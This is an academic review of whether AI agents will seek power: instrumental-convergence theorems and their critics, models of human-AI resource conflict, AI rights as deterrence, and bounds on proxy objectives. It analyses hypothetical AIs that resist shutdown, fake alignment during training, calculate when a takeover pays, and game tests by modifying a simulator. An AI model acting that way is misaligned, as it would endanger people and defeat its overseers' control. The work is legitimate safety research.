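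The catastrophic convergence conjecture could still be true if it is about the goals that AI systems actually acquire. Turner's argument depends on a form of instrumental convergence, because the robot leaves the button alone to protect its existing goal. For the same reason, it might want to stop anyone else from using the button to change that goal. Doing so would give it power over people, even though it has no interest in reward. But counting reward functions can't show whether training produces many agents with such far-sighted goals.

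### Whether useful things get pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often combine. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue power, and the third is that they would pursue it to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, but the argument that AI threatens humanity depends on the third.

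The claim that power is useful is the easiest to defend, perhaps too easy. Gallow points out that if power means being able to achieve your ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. But free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and that gives us no reason to expect a superintelligence to collect them. If power instead means having more options, it isn't always useful, since options take time to consider and may make other people resentful. Extra options don't harm the ideal agents in the theorems, because those agents choose instantly and nobody else is there to resent them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

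Useful things aren't always worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the probability of failure. Thorstad could use more money too, but wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

One reply is that a superintelligent agent would have to give up little to acquire power. Gallow answers that this assumes something about the agent's desires, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π might resent every second it spends conquering the world. This is a good answer for time and effort, but the probability of failure depends on the agent's abilities rather than its desires, and a more capable agent should fail less often.

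To see how far rationality alone would push an agent toward power, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws its desires at random. Each possible outcome for the world gets a number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are drawn independently, have the same average for every outcome, and are as likely to be high as low. If Sia then faces a single decision between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to acquire resources and the other is to give them away.

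With more than two actions, some biases do appear. The one least like those on Bostrom's list favors actions that leave less to chance. If an action has one certain result, Sia's expected utility for it can be very high or very low. If it has many possible results, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so it is less often the best choice and less often the worst. In an example with three actions, Gallow puts the chances of Sia choosing them at about 38, 33 and 29 percent, with the most predictable action first. This bias falls far short of a drive to take over the world. Gallow suspects that it could work against self-improvement, since Sia can't be sure what it would choose to do after becoming smarter.

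Gallow also finds a bias toward preserving desires, as Bostrom expected, though Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. The last bias is toward actions that allow more choices later. In the shutdown example, Sia has four complete plans, one for each final state, and three of them begin with staying on. If the four plans are equally likely to be the best, Sia has a three-quarters chance of staying on, as in Turner's example. So Gallow and Turner disagree more about the significance of the mathematics than about the mathematics itself. In discussion with a critic, Gallow added that having more choices later also tends to leave more to chance, and had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

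The weakest part of this argument is probably the way Gallow samples Sia's desires. Critics objected that Sia should value similar outcomes similarly. On Gallow's assumptions, how much Sia values a world with a million paperclips has no bearing on how much it values a world with a million and one. Most goals people have described aren't like that. If an agent wants more of something, whether paperclips or digits of π, extra energy and machinery will usually help, and the bias toward acquiring them could be strong. Gallow agreed that this was the place to object, but asked critics which distribution to use instead. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had in effect proposed one kind of answer by modeling goals that depend on resources, though this assumes part of what Bostrom wanted to show.

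Another reply is that an AI's desires won't be random, and that training might make power-seeking more likely than chance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a system with a misaligned goal might behave well during training because it expects people to penalize bad behavior. The high rewards it earns then reinforce the goal that motivated the good behavior. Once the system notices that training is over, it can seek power more openly. If this happens often, power-seeking could be common among trained systems even if it is rare among random goals.

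Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that AI systems that plan strategically to achieve problematic objectives will seek power by default. But he considers the possibility that training them not to isn't very hard. Humans may seek power because evolution often favored it and nobody was trying to prevent it, whereas an AI developer would be.

### Pursuing power to a catastrophic degree

An agent may pursue power without seeking enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Most people want to earn money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to control the whole human race. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show why AI systems would go so much further, and offers three objections.

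One objection is that the theorems suggest agents will avoid shutdown, which explains why a hostile AI would be hard to stop but not why it would be hostile. Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with any goal. An AI that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would have just as much reason to stay on. Turner and colleagues could answer that people control the off-switch, so taking control from people is a secure way to avoid shutdown. But whether an AI would do that still depends on how secure it wants to be and what it would sacrifice for that security.

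Thorstad also mentions Gallow's point that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This is a good reason not to kill everyone but a much weaker reason not to take control, since an AI in charge of everything could still interact with people whenever it liked.

Thorstad's second objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the AI does things like counting sheep. The AI can move freely between these states but can never leave them. If Dreamland has 97 final states and the rest of the world has 3, then 97 percent of permutations favor entering Dreamland. Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then building a Dreamland would be an easy way to make AI safe. Or they could say that a clever AI would see that all the Dreamland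 states are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, we can infer little about what the AI will do from the number of states, which also weakens the argument that it will avoid shutdown.

This is a serious problem for the counting argument. The number of outcomes depends on how we divide up the world, much as the prediction for *Montezuma's Revenge* depended on whether rewards attach to outcomes or actions. The best reply is to stop counting states and consider what the AI's goals are about. If an AI wants something in the outside world, the number of outcomes in Dreamland gives it no reason to go there. An AI that did want to count sheep forever would still run on real computers, which need electricity and which people can switch off. Thorstad assumes in his model that nobody can shut down Dreamland. Without that assumption, even an AI inside it could have a reason to seek power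 outside.

The third objection is that permuting an agent's values doesn't tell us how the agent will behave. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of these two outcomes produces someone who would rather rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more permutations that favor crime. But this doesn't mean that Thorstad could easily have become a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning don't pick values by shuffling them. Thorstad expects a superintelligent AI with reasonable but imperfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

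Turner and colleagues claimed only that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power-seeking under the theorem's conditions. Thorstad is right that we have other information. Krakovna and Kramar make the most direct attempt to include it, but they still shuffle the values of whatever training left open, and how much training leaves open is an empirical question.

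Thorstad is also unconvinced by informal arguments that AI systems will be badly misaligned. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not in a way that threatens anyone. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it accepts disempowering people. Stuart Russell's well-known example is an AI that gives everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can understand instructions much better than the example assumes, but it isn't strong evidence about how a more capable agent would behave with a real opportunity to gain power, because such an agent could know the right answer and not act on it.

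A small calculation shows what defenders of the conjecture have to establish. Suppose an AI can get 30 by its own standards without a takeover, 95 after a successful one and 0 after a failed attempt. If success has probability $p$, and the AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of $h$, then an attempt is worthwhile only if

$$p\,(95-h)>30$$

If $p$ is below about 32 percent, even an AI that cares nothing for people won't try, which is Gallow's point about costs and risks. If $p$ is 90 percent, an AI with $h$ above about 62 still won't try, which is Thorstad's point about competing values. Developers can try to raise $h$ through training, but $p$ is likely to rise as AI systems become more capable. For a similar reason, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that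 have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

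## Why conflict over resources may wait until agents are capable

If a takeover is worthwhile only when it will probably succeed, an agent could want more power for a long time without harming anyone. Turner's 2020 post on the conjecture allows for such a delay. A drawing shows two robots on opposite sides of the world, and Turner writes beside it that power-seekers may take a while to come into conflict, but that they will. The robots would come into conflict because they are in each other's way, not because they hate each other.

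Turner reasons that not everyone can be king. An agent that seeks power without concern for others tends to push them down "after a certain point", and most goals include no such concern. Turner doesn't prove this or say where the point lies. Turner is in effect predicting that agents will oppose each other more as they become more capable, meaning that they can reach more of the world and plan better how to change it.

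### Agents with identical rewards

In Turner's example of the seized settlement, the river is already polluted, so neither you nor the intruder can get drinking water, whoever controls the land. The two of you compete only for what the land can still provide, such as crops and ore. The intruder also needs guards to keep you out, and someone who couldn't hold the settlement would have much less reason to seize it.

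Agents can fight over resources even if their reward functions are identical. Turner gives the example of two agents that are each rewarded only for the coffee they drink themselves, so both try to secure as much as they can. They aren't aligned with each other because they don't want the same kinds of futures.

Ogre and Giant are a harder case. Both get reward for having power, again with identical reward functions. Most goals Ogre might pursue need resources, and Giant will keep Ogre from using them to protect its own power. Ogre could therefore gain power by dethroning Giant, and they can't both have the most power.

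The coffee drinkers compete only if coffee is scarce, so they could ignore each other on an island with more than they could ever drink. Ogre and Giant can't avoid competing, because neither ever has enough power. Turner grants that most agents aren't pure power maximizers but thinks they usually compete for resources in the same way. How soon they do so depends on what each agent can reach, what it can win and how much it still has to gain.

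### Reach, odds and diminishing returns

Imagine 100 units of resources in a row. A human can use the 30 units at one end. An AI that can reach 30 units from the other end takes nothing from the human, while one that can reach 90 overlaps with the human by 20. If the human can use $h$ units and the AI can reach $a$, the overlap is

$$\max(0,\; h+a-100)$$

The AI can increase its reach from 30 units to 70 without conflict. After that, every unit it gains is one the human was using. If the human became able to use 60 units, conflict would begin sooner, once the AI could reach more than 40.

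This delay depends on the AI and the human starting at opposite ends. Real AI systems start in data centers that people own, using electricity that people could use for something else. They are more like an AI that starts inside the human's 30 units, where a dispute could arise as soon as people wanted something back.

An agent may also be able to reach a resource but not to win a fight over it. Suppose the resource is worth 50 units to the agent, and fighting for it uses up 10 units whatever the outcome. With a 10 percent chance of winning, the expected gain is 0.1 × 50 − 10 = −5, so the agent should not fight. With a 60 percent chance, the expected gain is 20. The agent gains on average only if its chance of winning is above 20 percent.

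That figure changes if the agent already has something to lose. Suppose it holds resources worth 30, which it would keep by staying peaceful and lose if defeated. It should then fight only if $80p-10>30$, where $p$ is its chance of winning, so $p$ must be above 50 percent. But if it expects people to shut it down anyway, peace is worth nothing to it, and it should fight if $p$ is above 12.5 percent. An agent that thinks it is about to lose everything may therefore fight while it is still weak.

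Diminishing returns can also delay conflict. Turner guesses that an AI could go from 50 to 90 percent of its maximum attainable utility (AU) just by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, whereas going from 90 to 99 percent probably involves taking power away from people. Suppose, for example, that an AI with $r$ units of resources attains a fraction $r/(r+1)$ of its maximum AU. It needs 1 unit for 50 percent, 9 for 90 percent and 99 for 99 percent. In the row of 100 units, it can reach 90 percent without coming near the human, but to reach 99 percent it would have to take 29 of the human's 30 units.

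The same numbers are a reason to doubt that this AI would attack. With the 70 units that nobody else is using, it already has 98.6 percent of its maximum AU, and taking 29 more would add only 0.4 percentage points. If defeat meant losing everything, it would need about a 99.6 percent chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile. So goals like this may never lead to conflict unless taking resources from people is nearly risk-free. This reasoning doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer that values the thousandth factory as much as the first.

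### How power becomes scarcer as players improve

The theorems about power-seeking concern one agent in a fixed environment. When other agents are present, what you can achieve also depends on what they do. A colleague on a joint project might follow your every instruction or smash your laptop, and will more likely do something in between. In 2021, Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the definition of power to such cases, with Turner as mentor. The idea is to hold everyone else's strategy fixed and ask how well a player could do in response, averaged over the goals the player might have:

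$$\mathrm{Power}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i}\, r_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is player $i$'s goal, $a_i$ is an action, $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies, and $r_i$ is the player's expected reward.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$, so one player's gain is another's loss. Stavrianos proved that the players' powers in such a game add up to at least $c$, and to exactly $c$ only in a Nash equilibrium, where each player is already responding to the others as well as possible. A player's power is at least the reward the player gets, and the two are equal only if the player is making the best possible response. Adding this up over all the players gives the result.

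Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners playing chess. Both make so many mistakes that either could win by playing perfectly from then on, so both have the power to win, although only one will.

Suppose a human and an AI each hold 50 units of resources. A careless player leaves 20 of its units unguarded, and a careful player guards everything and takes whatever the other leaves unguarded.

| | Human gets | AI gets | Human's power | AI's power | Total power |
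|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careless | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Only the AI is careful | 30 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

When the AI becomes careful, its power stays at 70, because it could have taken the unguarded units all along. The human's power drops from 70 to 50, because the AI no longer leaves any units unguarded. Stavrianos concluded that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and use their opportunities. Stavrianos also concluded that this matches Turner's picture, in which agents don't fight over resources until they are advanced enough.

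The match is only partial. Total power falls by 40 between the first row and the last, but the human has 50 units in both. The human has less only in the middle row, where the AI has improved and the human hasn't. The theorem therefore describes how easy opportunities disappear, but it doesn't address unequal improvement, which is the source of the danger to people.

A reader objected that the result was obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves less for the others. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious beforehand. Turner had expected the players' powers always to add up to the constant, and was surprised that they don't. Turner also mentioned that the definition leaves out the power to commit first. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and one who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. An agent that can commit first may gain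 a great deal without having more resources or playing better afterwards.

The larger limitation is that few real conflicts are constant-sum. *Zero sum is a misnomer* points out that the payoffs in game theory are utilities, not money or property, so a transfer can be zero-sum in resources but far from zero-sum in utility. For example, suppose that in the row of 100 units the human also attains $r/(r+1)$ of their maximum AU. If the AI takes 29 of the human's 30 units, the human drops from 97 to 50 percent, while the AI gains less than half a percentage point. Such an AI would lose almost nothing by leaving people most of what they have.

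*Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* (2021) describes a follow-up project that treats constant-sum games as one end of a scale. The other end is games in which all players receive the same reward, where power doesn't seem to be scarce in the relevant sense. The hypothesis is that power becomes scarcer as goals become less aligned. That is plausible, but the theorem covers only constant-sum games, and most pairs of agents fall between the two ends.

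### A simulated human and a simulated AI

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, examined the middle of the scale by simulating a human and an AI with unrelated goals. They first trained the human to pursue many randomly drawn goals while the AI moved at random. They then kept the human's learned behavior fixed and trained the AI to do as well as possible against it, assuming that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people. Finally, they calculated both agents' power for every pair of positions on a grid. A correlation of 1 between the two agents' power would mean that the same positions favor both, while a negative correlation would mean that positions good for one tend to be bad for the other.

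On a grid of nine squares, the correlation between the human's power and the AI's power was 1 when the two agents had identical rewards. When their rewards were unrelated, it was about −0.5, even though the agents could pass through each other. The human had the most power when it stood in the center and the AI stood in a corner. The correlation between their powers reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, though the 0.2 figure depends on how the researchers mixed shared and unrelated goals.

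Harris and Suo then used a maze with 31 open squares, keeping the goals unrelated. They varied how far-sighted the agents were and whether both could stand on the same square. The table gives the correlation between the agents' powers.

| | Can share a square | Cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma=0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted ($\gamma=0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Preventing the agents from sharing a square made the short-sighted ones less opposed, because agents that are side by side restrict each other's movements and both benefit from keeping apart. The same rule made the far-sighted ones more opposed, because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's power was highest in the positions that let it do this. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9, which surprised the researchers.

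The corridor is the best experimental illustration of Turner's claim, since the AI had no use for trapping the human until it looked far enough ahead. But across the table as a whole, opposition doesn't grow with foresight. The far-sighted pair was less opposed than the short-sighted one when the agents could share a square, and equally opposed when they couldn't. Foresight is also only one part of capability. The AI always had the advantage of learning last, so the experiments can't show what happens as an AI overtakes people.

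The design may also exaggerate the conflict. Each reward depended on where both agents were, so whenever the AI moved, the human faced an entirely new set of rewards. In real life, one person's movement rarely changes another's prospects so completely. Harris called the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, at least in the settings tested. The researchers were more cautious about generalizing and described their conclusions as based on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study.

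A reader suggested that two agents with the same goal could still end up fighting if neither can see what the other is thinking. Both might want exactly the same house built, but each might protect itself and gather resources in case the other gets the house wrong. The simulations couldn't test this because the simulated AI knew everything relevant about the human's behavior, which ruled out this kind of mistrust.

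### Taking resources from a region

Some critics think that powerful AI systems would leave people alone because the universe has plenty of resources, or would cooperate because cooperation is useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to test such arguments. In the model, the world is divided into separate regions, and an agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it spends there. Its actions can also yield new resources, which it can use in any region.

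Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where people live. If it can extract resources there without a net loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy extracts something from that region. Caring a little isn't enough to prevent this. If the agent would lose at most 5 units of value, by its own standards, from wrecking the region, it will still exploit the region when the resources let it gain more than 5 elsewhere.

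Their example is a universe made of bits. An agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region of four 0s, and people live in another region of four bits. If it leaves the people alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to change the other two, and ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four human bits, it can change all four of its own 0s into 1s. An agent that also wants 1s in the human region will turn as many bits there into 1s as it can and burn nearly all the rest, so people who wanted some other pattern there won't get it.

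In this model, abundant resources elsewhere don't protect people. Even if the asteroid belt is full of better resources, the agent has no reason to leave the Earth alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that critics would have to show that exploiting the Earth uses more resources than it yields, which is hard when a square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

The model implies that agents will trade and cooperate for as long as this gains them more than seizing resources would. It can also represent regions that an agent can't reach until it has acquired the means to travel there. The model supports Turner's claim that agents will eventually compete, but it assumes that the agent always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can't be used to predict when an agent with limited abilities would start competing.

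### The attraction of near-absolute power

If capability matters mainly because it improves an agent's prospects, instrumental convergence should predict some agents' behavior better than others'. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches this conclusion by treating power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. More power in this sense is sometimes clearly better, but ranking two situations often requires knowing what the agent wants.

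Tarsney proves this with a choice between two options, illustrated here with ten outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An easy-to-please agent values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

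| | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1 |

The two agents disagree about which of the limited options is better, so we can't predict what an unknown agent would choose just from the fact that power is generally useful. For both agents, absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as anything else, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good.

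This is why Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive when such power is within reach. It may have relatively little predictive value in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and no agent can hope to control everything. This fits Turner's claim about delay, but Tarsney doesn't predict that every capable agent will attempt a takeover. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that can expect very good results anyway and for those that would have to sacrifice a lot. The easy-to-please agent falls under the first exception because it can already guarantee itself a 1 by ruling out the outcome it dislikes.

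Tarsney also doesn't assume that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever another suggested. Each of them then has absolute power over the toppings. Power comes at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, which presumably describes people and an AI with an unaligned goal. Tarsney leaves it to future work to determine exactly when seeking power means disempowering others.

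### Trade, law and deterrence

Capable humans mostly get along without trying to conquer each other, and perhaps capable AI systems would too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could bring this about. They focus mainly on moderately powerful AI systems, which fall between those that people can reliably control and those that could reliably overpower humanity. These systems have some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an all-out conflict.

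Salib and Goldstein don't think such systems would be peaceful under present law. A company owns its AI and has strong reason to shut it down or reprogram it if the AI's goals are only partly right. The AI has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to act. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment hardly helps, because it already expects people to switch it off. An agent in this situation might fight even with only a 12.5 percent chance of winning.

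So conflict could come earlier than the picture of the two robots suggests. People and AI systems might fight before the AI can take much from anyone, because each side fears what the other will do later.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a disease. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, and attacking would mean losing all future bargains. They couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to enforce it. A right not to be shut down would, on its own, work less well than these bargaining rights, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI improved, and it would help AI systems mainly at people's expense.

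Whether trade prevents conflict depends on what the AI could get by force. Suppose it gains 5 a year by trading with people, or could lose 10 once to seize resources that yield 6 a year, with no chance of failure. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a steady income of 1 a year is worth 10 in total, so trade and seizure are both worth 50. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, trade is worth 500 and seizure 590. Looking further ahead favors whichever option yields more each year, which isn't always trade. If trade yielded 7 a year, it would be better than seizure at any $\gamma$.

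Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep trade worthwhile for longer than many people think. For example, an AI might be able to produce 100 designs or make 20 repairs in an hour, while a human could produce 1 design or make 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it could produce 5 designs in the time it takes to make one repair. If it trades the human 1 design for each repair, the human gets 2 designs an hour instead of 1, and the AI ends up with 8 more designs than if it had made those repairs itself.

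In this example, both can gain from trade if each keeps what they own, but the AI might gain more by taking what the human owns. It would if the land and energy that support the human let it produce more than 8 extra designs an hour, and nothing else stopped it from taking them. Comparative advantage is therefore a weaker protection than it first appears, and would probably have to be combined with law and deterrence.

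Deterrence works as long as people can impose serious losses on AI systems, and they could lose that ability as the systems become more capable. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system strong enough to overpower humanity might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. An AI whose goals are easy to satisfy would be safer at that stage, because it would have little to gain from attacking. But developers would have to know that its goals were easy to satisfy, and they may not be able to learn this by observing it while it is weak.

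### What peaceful behavior in weak agents shows

Suppose an AI is equally likely to be peaceful by nature or an opportunist that is peaceful only because it would lose a fight. If neither kind would attack yet, a thousand days without an attack would not change those odds. If an opportunist had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of misjudging its strength and attacking, a thousand quiet days would reduce the probability that the AI is an opportunist from 50 to about 27 percent. A more competent opportunist would make fewer such mistakes, so people would learn less from its quiet days.

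An AI's behavior is more informative when it has, or believes it has, a real opportunity, such as a chance to take a small resource without anyone noticing. Declining many such opportunities would be evidence of restraint, although an AI that suspected a test would also have reason to decline.

It would be just as wrong to treat peacefulness as a sign of hidden hostility, because attributing every year without conflict to weakness makes Turner's claim impossible to refute. Testing the claim requires predicting what an AI will start doing as its reach and its chances of winning improve. Even then, watching for a gradual trend may not give much warning. Someone who examined the AI in the maze only at values of $\gamma$ below 0.9 would have seen no sign that it could benefit from trapping the human.

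## A mathematical model in which greater competence causes catastrophe

An AI can also become more dangerous as it improves even if it isn't competing with anyone. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective does worse for people than an agent that acts at random. An objective is consequentialist if it scores only the outcomes of the agent's actions.

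Their example is an AI agent that writes code for an energy grid. It scores better when there are fewer outages, and its code has to pass regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so its code keeps passing. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A less competent agent might never have found this strategy.

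The designer can forbid any trick once somebody has thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible tricks to rule out in advance. Their theorems are an attempt to measure how many tricks would be too many to rule out.

### The designer's reward and the proxy

In the model, an outcome $o$ is the complete record of what the agent observes. For the grid agent, that means every request, data file and test log it will ever receive. The true reward $r^*(o)$ is how much the designer values that outcome, with a maximum of 1. The designer can't write $r^*$ down in full, so gives the agent a proxy $\hat r$. The agent knows how the world will respond to its actions, and it follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

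The mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$ measures how many bits the proxy carries about the true reward. Mutual information is also used to define empowerment. If the true reward is equally likely to be any of eight functions, a proxy that identifies it carries 3 bits, a proxy that narrows it to two functions carries 2 bits, and an unrelated proxy carries none. If the designer conveys their preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least $I(r^*;\hat r)$ bits long.

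The model treats people as uncertain about their own preferences. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a follow-up from November, explains that designers could in principle write their preferences out as a program, given enough time, but they don't know which program it would be until they have done so.

### When performance counts as catastrophic

Two reference points determine what counts as a catastrophe. The first is the contemporary value $V_0$, the best expected true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve. An uninformed policy is one chosen without specific knowledge of the environment or of $r^*$. Leaving the grid's software alone might be such a policy, and it can do fairly well because people have already arranged the grid to suit themselves.

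The primordial value $\overline V$ is the best that a capable agent achieves for people when its *objective* is uninformed. This agent understands the grid perfectly but rearranges it for reasons unrelated to anything people want, so $\overline V$ is typically much lower than $V_0$. The threshold for catastrophe, $V^\dagger$, lies between the two:

$$\overline V+\frac{\overline\sigma}{2}\;\le\; V^\dagger\;\le\; V_0$$

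Here $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the agent with the uninformed objective produces. If $\overline V$ is 0.01, $\overline\sigma$ is 0.02 and $V_0$ is 0.5, the threshold may lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5.

Whether an agent counts as catastrophic depends on the threshold for expected value, and the label implies a worse expected outcome when the threshold is lower. An agent with an expected value of 0.3 is catastrophic if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, even an agent with a 49 percent chance of producing a perfect world and a 51 percent chance of producing a worthless one would count as catastrophic.

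The November definition allows for degrees. It compares the value an agent achieves with a baseline value, which is the value if nobody deploys the agent, and an orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If these are 0.5 and 0.01, an agent that achieves 0.255 has undone half of the baseline's advantage over the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls just below the baseline, which is bad but not catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues measure against the orthogonal value rather than the worst possible outcome because they are worried about indifferent agents, not malicious ones. For example, people who cut down a rainforest do terrible harm to its animals, but much less than if they had set out to torture them.

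### The information a safe objective needs

A simplified case shows why a safe objective takes so many bits. Suppose 2 percent of outcomes are good and the rest are worthless. The outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which group that will be. The agent then learns which group is attainable and brings about whichever outcome in it has the highest proxy reward.

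If the proxy carries no information about a group, its top-ranked outcome there has a 2 percent chance of being good. Raising that to 50 percent takes at least

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.02}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.98}\approx 1.84 \text{ bits}$$

This expression is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and the designer needs about 1,840 bits for all of them. Concentrating on half of the groups, by raising 500 to 98 percent and leaving the rest at 2 percent, gives the same average but takes about 2,700 bits.

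The general theorem has the same form. If the agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\overline V+\tfrac{\overline\sigma}{2}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{KL}}(a\,\|\,b)$ compares a probability of $a$ with a probability of $b$, as in the calculation above. To find $p_{\text{att}}$, take each outcome's probability of coming about if a capable agent aims for it, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible, and then take the highest of these. In the simplified case it is 1/1,000. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that what is attainable doesn't depend on what the designer values.

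With the numbers above and $p_{\text{att}}$ equal to one in a million, a designer who conveys only 1,000 bits can't get an expected value above about 0.025 from the capable agent, whereas an uninformed policy would have achieved 0.5. In this model, the agent's competence causes the damage because it lets the agent find whichever attainable outcome the proxy overrates.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the grid agent, a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. The illustrative numbers give a much smaller total. At 1.84 bits each, a billion contingencies take about 230 megabytes. A single contingency would take terabytes only if the primordial value were extremely close to zero, because with a threshold of 0.5, each halving of the lower limit adds only half a bit.

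Still, learning 1.84 billion bits from human feedback would require people to compare at least 1.84 billion pairs of outcomes, because a yes-or-no judgment carries at most one bit. AI systems also learn about human preferences from the text they train on, which could supply many of the missing bits. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper, derives a different lower bound from how much agents must communicate to reach agreement. The amount of communication can grow exponentially with the size of the task space, which also suggests that a complete specification is impractical.

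### Limiting capability by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues don't conclude that a poor proxy is useless. They consider an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies, which all look equally good to the designer, and shifts only partly toward those with high proxy reward:

$$P_\lambda(\pi)\;\propto\;P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

Here $P_0$ gives each of these policies the same probability, $\hat f(\pi)$ is a policy's expected proxy reward, and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. They proved that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some $\lambda$ above zero do better than the contemporary value. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. It requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies that look equally good really differ.

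The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward, scaled down, plus random noise. Weakly optimizing this proxy favors better policies on average, because the noise is as likely to help a good policy as a bad one. The initial gain is proportional to how much the policies' true values vary.

Suppose there are 1,000 policies. Of these, 500 are worth 1 and have a proxy reward of 1, and 499 are worth 0 and have a proxy reward of 0. The last policy exploits a loophole, so it has a proxy reward of 3 even though it is worth 0.

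| Optimization pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of choosing the loophole | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.02 |

The best pressure here is around 2, but the designer would have to know about the loophole to calculate that. The theorem guarantees only that a good setting exists, so the designer may not be able to find it.

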